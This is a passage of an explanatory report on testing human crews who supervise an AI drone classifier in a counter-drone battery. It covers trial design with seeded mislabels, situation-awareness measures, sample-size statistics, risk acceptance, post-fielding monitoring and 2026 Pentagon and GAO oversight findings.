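| Simulator | Run whole attacks with wrong labels and broken equipment | Tired crews accept wrong labels |
| Field trial | Use the real radar, weather and drones, with the launcher disconnected | Glare hides the camera image |
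| Operational test | Have ordinary units stand full watches and fire at target drones | Crews leave out steps they followed in the simulator |
| Service | Log errors, stops and overrides | A new type of drone confuses the classifier |

The field trial is mainly *developmental testing*, which checks whether equipment meets its specification. *Operational testing* checks whether units can use the equipment for its intended purpose. In the US Air Force, developmental testing centres on flight safety and operational testing on tactics and operating concepts, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A stop control that responds in half a second could pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because operators don't use it.

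A system that passes a test at one stage may not pass at the next. For example, a supplier may compress the classifier to fit the smaller computer in the battery, which can change some of the labels it assigns. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider this effect.

### A trial for the battery

The trial needs crews like those who will serve on the battery. Evaluators should draw them from ordinary units and train them on the standard course. The supplier's own staff know the software too well. Twelve crews of three could each complete eight simulator sessions:

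| Condition | Sessions per crew | Tracks per session | Seeded errors across all crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, quiet (4 hours) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Rested, busy (1 hour) | 1 | 40 | 12 |
| Tired, quiet (4 hours) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Tired, busy (1 hour) | 5 | 40 | 60 |

In these sessions, each seeded error is a light aircraft labelled "hostile drone". The plan puts most of them in sessions where the crew is tired and busy, because crews will probably do worst there. Sessions average one error each, but some should have none and others two, or the crew will relax after the first. Evaluators should also add a few drones labelled as birds and score those separately.

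For the tired sessions, crews would sleep for a week about as little as they do in service, then work between 02:00 and 06:00. Wrist monitors would show whether they were short of sleep. Participants must be free to withdraw, and none should drive home afterwards.

The errors should come from the classifier's real mistakes on recorded tracks, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Neither the supplier nor the instructors should see them beforehand. Similarly, the Department of Defense bars developers from seeing the independent test set that testers use to judge a model. That set must include examples unlike the training data.

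### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the buyer needs, along with the workload and fatigue scores that help to explain them:

- *Intervention:* the share of seeded errors the crew corrects or stops. Evaluators should separate errors caught before launch from those caught while the interceptor is flying.
- *Response time:* the time from the cue to the crew's action. A missing response counts as late.
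- *False aborts:* the share of correctly labelled drones that the crew wrongly stops engaging.
- *Situation awareness:* the share of questions about the current situation that the crew answers correctly.

Intervention and false aborts need separate limits, so that a crew cannot pass by stopping every shot.

A widely used way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. Evaluators freeze the simulator at a moment the crew can't predict, blank the screens and ask each person a few questions. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. In the battery, they might ask:

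- Which tracks are within 3 km? (perceiving)
- Which label does not fit the other evidence? (understanding)
- What will the launcher do in the next 20 seconds if nobody acts? (anticipating)

Suppose evaluators freeze the simulator three times for each of the 12 crews. In the 36 freezes, the tracking operators place the nearby tracks correctly 33 times, but the commanders know what the launcher will do next only 22 times. The display of the launcher's mode then needs improving, even if no crew has fired at the wrong object yet.

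SAGAT depends on freezing the action, which evaluators can't do with a real drone. A freeze also spoils the timing of the response it interrupts, so evaluators need separate runs to measure response times. Crews start to memorise whatever they expect to be asked about, which is a reason to vary the questions. A wrong answer about a track's altitude may not matter if the altitude is always on the screen, because the operator can check it when needed. In a field trial, evaluators can ask similar questions over the radio while the screens stay on, and time the answers.

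### How many trials

In the earlier test of the identification display, 29 clean runs supported a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, 59 clean, independent trials support a miss rate below 5%, and 299 support one below 1%. A single miss raises all three numbers:

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
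| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A small test that allows no misses also often rejects good designs. Crews with a true miss rate of 2%, well under a 5% limit, would get through 59 trials without a miss only 30% of the time. If the buyer ran 181 trials and allowed up to four misses, the same crews would pass about 70% of the time, so the supplier has a reason to want the larger test. A pass would still rule out a miss rate of 5% or more.

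These figures assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same crew are not. If four crews in five caught every wrong label and the fifth missed half of them, the average miss rate would be 10%. Evaluators who ran all 60 trials under fatigue and heavy workload with one crew would then have an 80% chance of picking a good crew and seeing no misses. With 12 crews and five trials each, that chance would fall to about 8%.

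A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same crew. With five trials per crew and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials count as about 33 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.8). If none of them has a miss, they support a miss rate below about 9%, not 5%. To get the equivalent of 59 independent trials, the buyer would need 22 crews. Running more sessions with the same 12 crews would help much less.

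Trials offer even fewer chances to surprise a crew. A crew that knows the trial is about mislabelled aircraft will check every altitude, which it may not do after three uneventful weeks at a base. Even one encounter makes a difference, as drivers in the review of car take-overs by Zhang and colleagues responded about a second faster the second time. Evaluators should therefore report the result of each crew's first seeded error separately. Twelve crews provide only 12 first encounters, and if they catch all 12, the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 22%.

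Evaluators would be wrong to hide from the crews that the trial may contain false labels, but they need not say what kind or when they might appear. They should also ask crews who have finished not to discuss the sessions with crews still waiting.

### From results to a decision

The buyer should write down the limits, and what follows from missing them, before the first session. There are four possible decisions:

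| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | Crews meet every limit in every condition the battery will face |
| Restrict | Crews meet the limits in some conditions, and the base can keep to those |
| Redesign | The misses share a cause that designers can remove |
| Reject | No affordable change gives crews enough time or evidence |

Suppose the crews miss 4 of the 60 errors (6.7%) when tired and busy, and none of the 12 when rested and busy. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate for tired, busy crews could be as high as 15%, even before any correction for repeated crews. These results are weak evidence for restricting the battery to rested crews. Crews with a miss rate of 6.7% would catch all 12 errors about 44% of the time, so rest may have made no difference.

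Examining the four misses first makes more sense. If a radio window covered the altitude in three of them, the designers should move the window, and evaluators should repeat the sessions with tired crews, using new errors. If the misses have nothing in common, the buyer can pay for more trials with rested crews before relying on that restriction.

Someone then has to accept the remaining risk in writing. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, a program executive officer can accept serious ones, and only the service's acquisition executive can accept high ones. MIL-STD-882, the system safety standard, grades a risk by its severity and probability. An accident that could kill someone is a serious risk even if it is unlikely during the system's life, and a high one if it will probably happen at some point. The battery's program manager could therefore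 accept the risk of shooting down a crewed aircraft without a more senior official only if it were so unlikely that people could assume it would not happen. For serious and high risks, the standard also requires a user representative to agree formally.

The official deciding whether to accept the system needs to see the expected number of accidents as well as the miss rate. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly labeled five friendly objects as hostile over several months. If crews miss 5% of such errors, each battery would fire at an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 friendly objects in that time, and twenty batteries would fire at five in total. The official responsible for all twenty may find that risk unacceptable even if it looks small at a single battery.

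### What reopens the decision

Acceptance covers the battery as tested, with a particular classifier, screen, crew size, watch pattern and mix of local traffic. A change to any of these can make the test results outdated. The Department of Defense requires program managers to set criteria for further operational testing after fielding, and test plans must include a way to monitor for changes in the design or environment. Testers must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly.

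Monitoring needs a threshold for action. If the battery normally produces five wrong hostile labels over several months, it would produce ten or more in the same period by chance only about 3% of the time. Ten would therefore be a reasonable threshold for returning the launcher to control by consent and starting an investigation. Going back to the previous classifier carries a risk, because a crew trained on the new one may no longer expect the old one's mistakes.

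The count includes only errors that somebody notices. A crew may never learn that a destroyed "drone" was a large bird. Engineers should therefore review the camera recordings of a random sample of tracks each week, including tracks that nobody questioned.

*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that traditional methods for testing people and equipment need adapting for AI that requires monitoring after deployment. For the battery, that would mean repeating some crew sessions every few months, since crews may rely more on the label as they get used to it.

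### Monitoring and staffing in 2026

On 14 October 2026 the US government's audit office published GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February, and GAO surveyed officials about ten. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR, gives the main answers:

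- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the system's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because a team has to identify a risk before it can reduce it. The third is more worrying, because a monitoring plan needs data links, storage and staff that are hard to add later. But some of the projects were still at an early stage, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most of those surveyed had taken at least initial steps. GAO selected the ten uses, so the results don't show that 30% of all Pentagon AI lacks monitoring.

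The office that should help such teams is short of people. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A working council where units could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties in that period that collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

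A battery project therefore needs its own human-factors specialist to design its crew trial, rather than counting on central experts. It also needs money for monitoring in its original budget.

### Reusing tests to field counter-drone weapons faster

The Pentagon is also trying to shorten approvals. Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, approvers must use relevant clearances and test results from other services and agencies. When testing points to low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about 10 days. According to Vincent, the corrected version of 5 November mostly changed which lawyers handle those reviews.

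The rule on safety reviews matters most for the battery. According to the press release *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a service that has reviewed a weapon's safety in a given configuration and use may repeat the review only if a significant change has introduced a new risk. If "configuration" covers only hardware and software, a base could end up relying on a review done with crews twice the size of its own.

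There is a good case for speed. Drones are already flying over American bases, and a base that waits six months for a second review of an identical battery has no battery during that time. Repeating a test in the same conditions adds little information, and early use produces data that no simulator can. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued more broadly that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Good testing can also save time. GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing, covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds to help get better weapons to troops sooner.

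Each configuration should be tested because local traffic is one of the software's inputs, and the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that small changes in input can alter a learned model's output. Ordinary objects that are rare on a test range can also be mistaken for drones. In February 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column, border officers near El Paso fired a Pentagon laser at metallic party balloons, which they had mistaken for cartel drones, and shot them down. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed the surrounding airspace the next day.

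Five departments, including Defense, have since agreed to work with the FAA on counter-drone systems. The FAA will assess the safety risks of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments have not published the agreement's text. Restricting the airspace would help the battery a great deal, because it removes the aircraft that a crew is most likely to mistake for a drone. Testers would still need to find out whether the crew would notice an aircraft that strayed in.

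The two positions are easier to reconcile for the battery than they first appear, because a second base with the same equipment can reuse much of the evidence, namely the results on the launcher, the interlocks and the stop control. It should still run a short crew trial with its own traffic, perhaps 12 sessions with one seeded error in each. Crews that miss 20% of errors would catch all 12 only about 7% of the time, so the trial would probably expose a large drop in performance. It would not detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8%.

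The memorandum leaves room for such a trial. It allows conditional approvals, and it does not count the delivery of a system as a success unless operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely. The second base's approval might read:

> *The base may use the battery for 90 days under control by consent only, while air traffic control keeps crewed aircraft at least 15 km away. The approval shall lapse unless the base completes 12 crew sessions in that time and sends the results to the official who accepted the risk.*

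The figures are illustrative. Commanders will probably come under pressure to extend the 90 days, particularly if the crew has performed well against drones in the meantime. Successful shots at drones are not evidence that the crew would hold fire on a light aircraft, so an extension should still depend on the 12 sessions.
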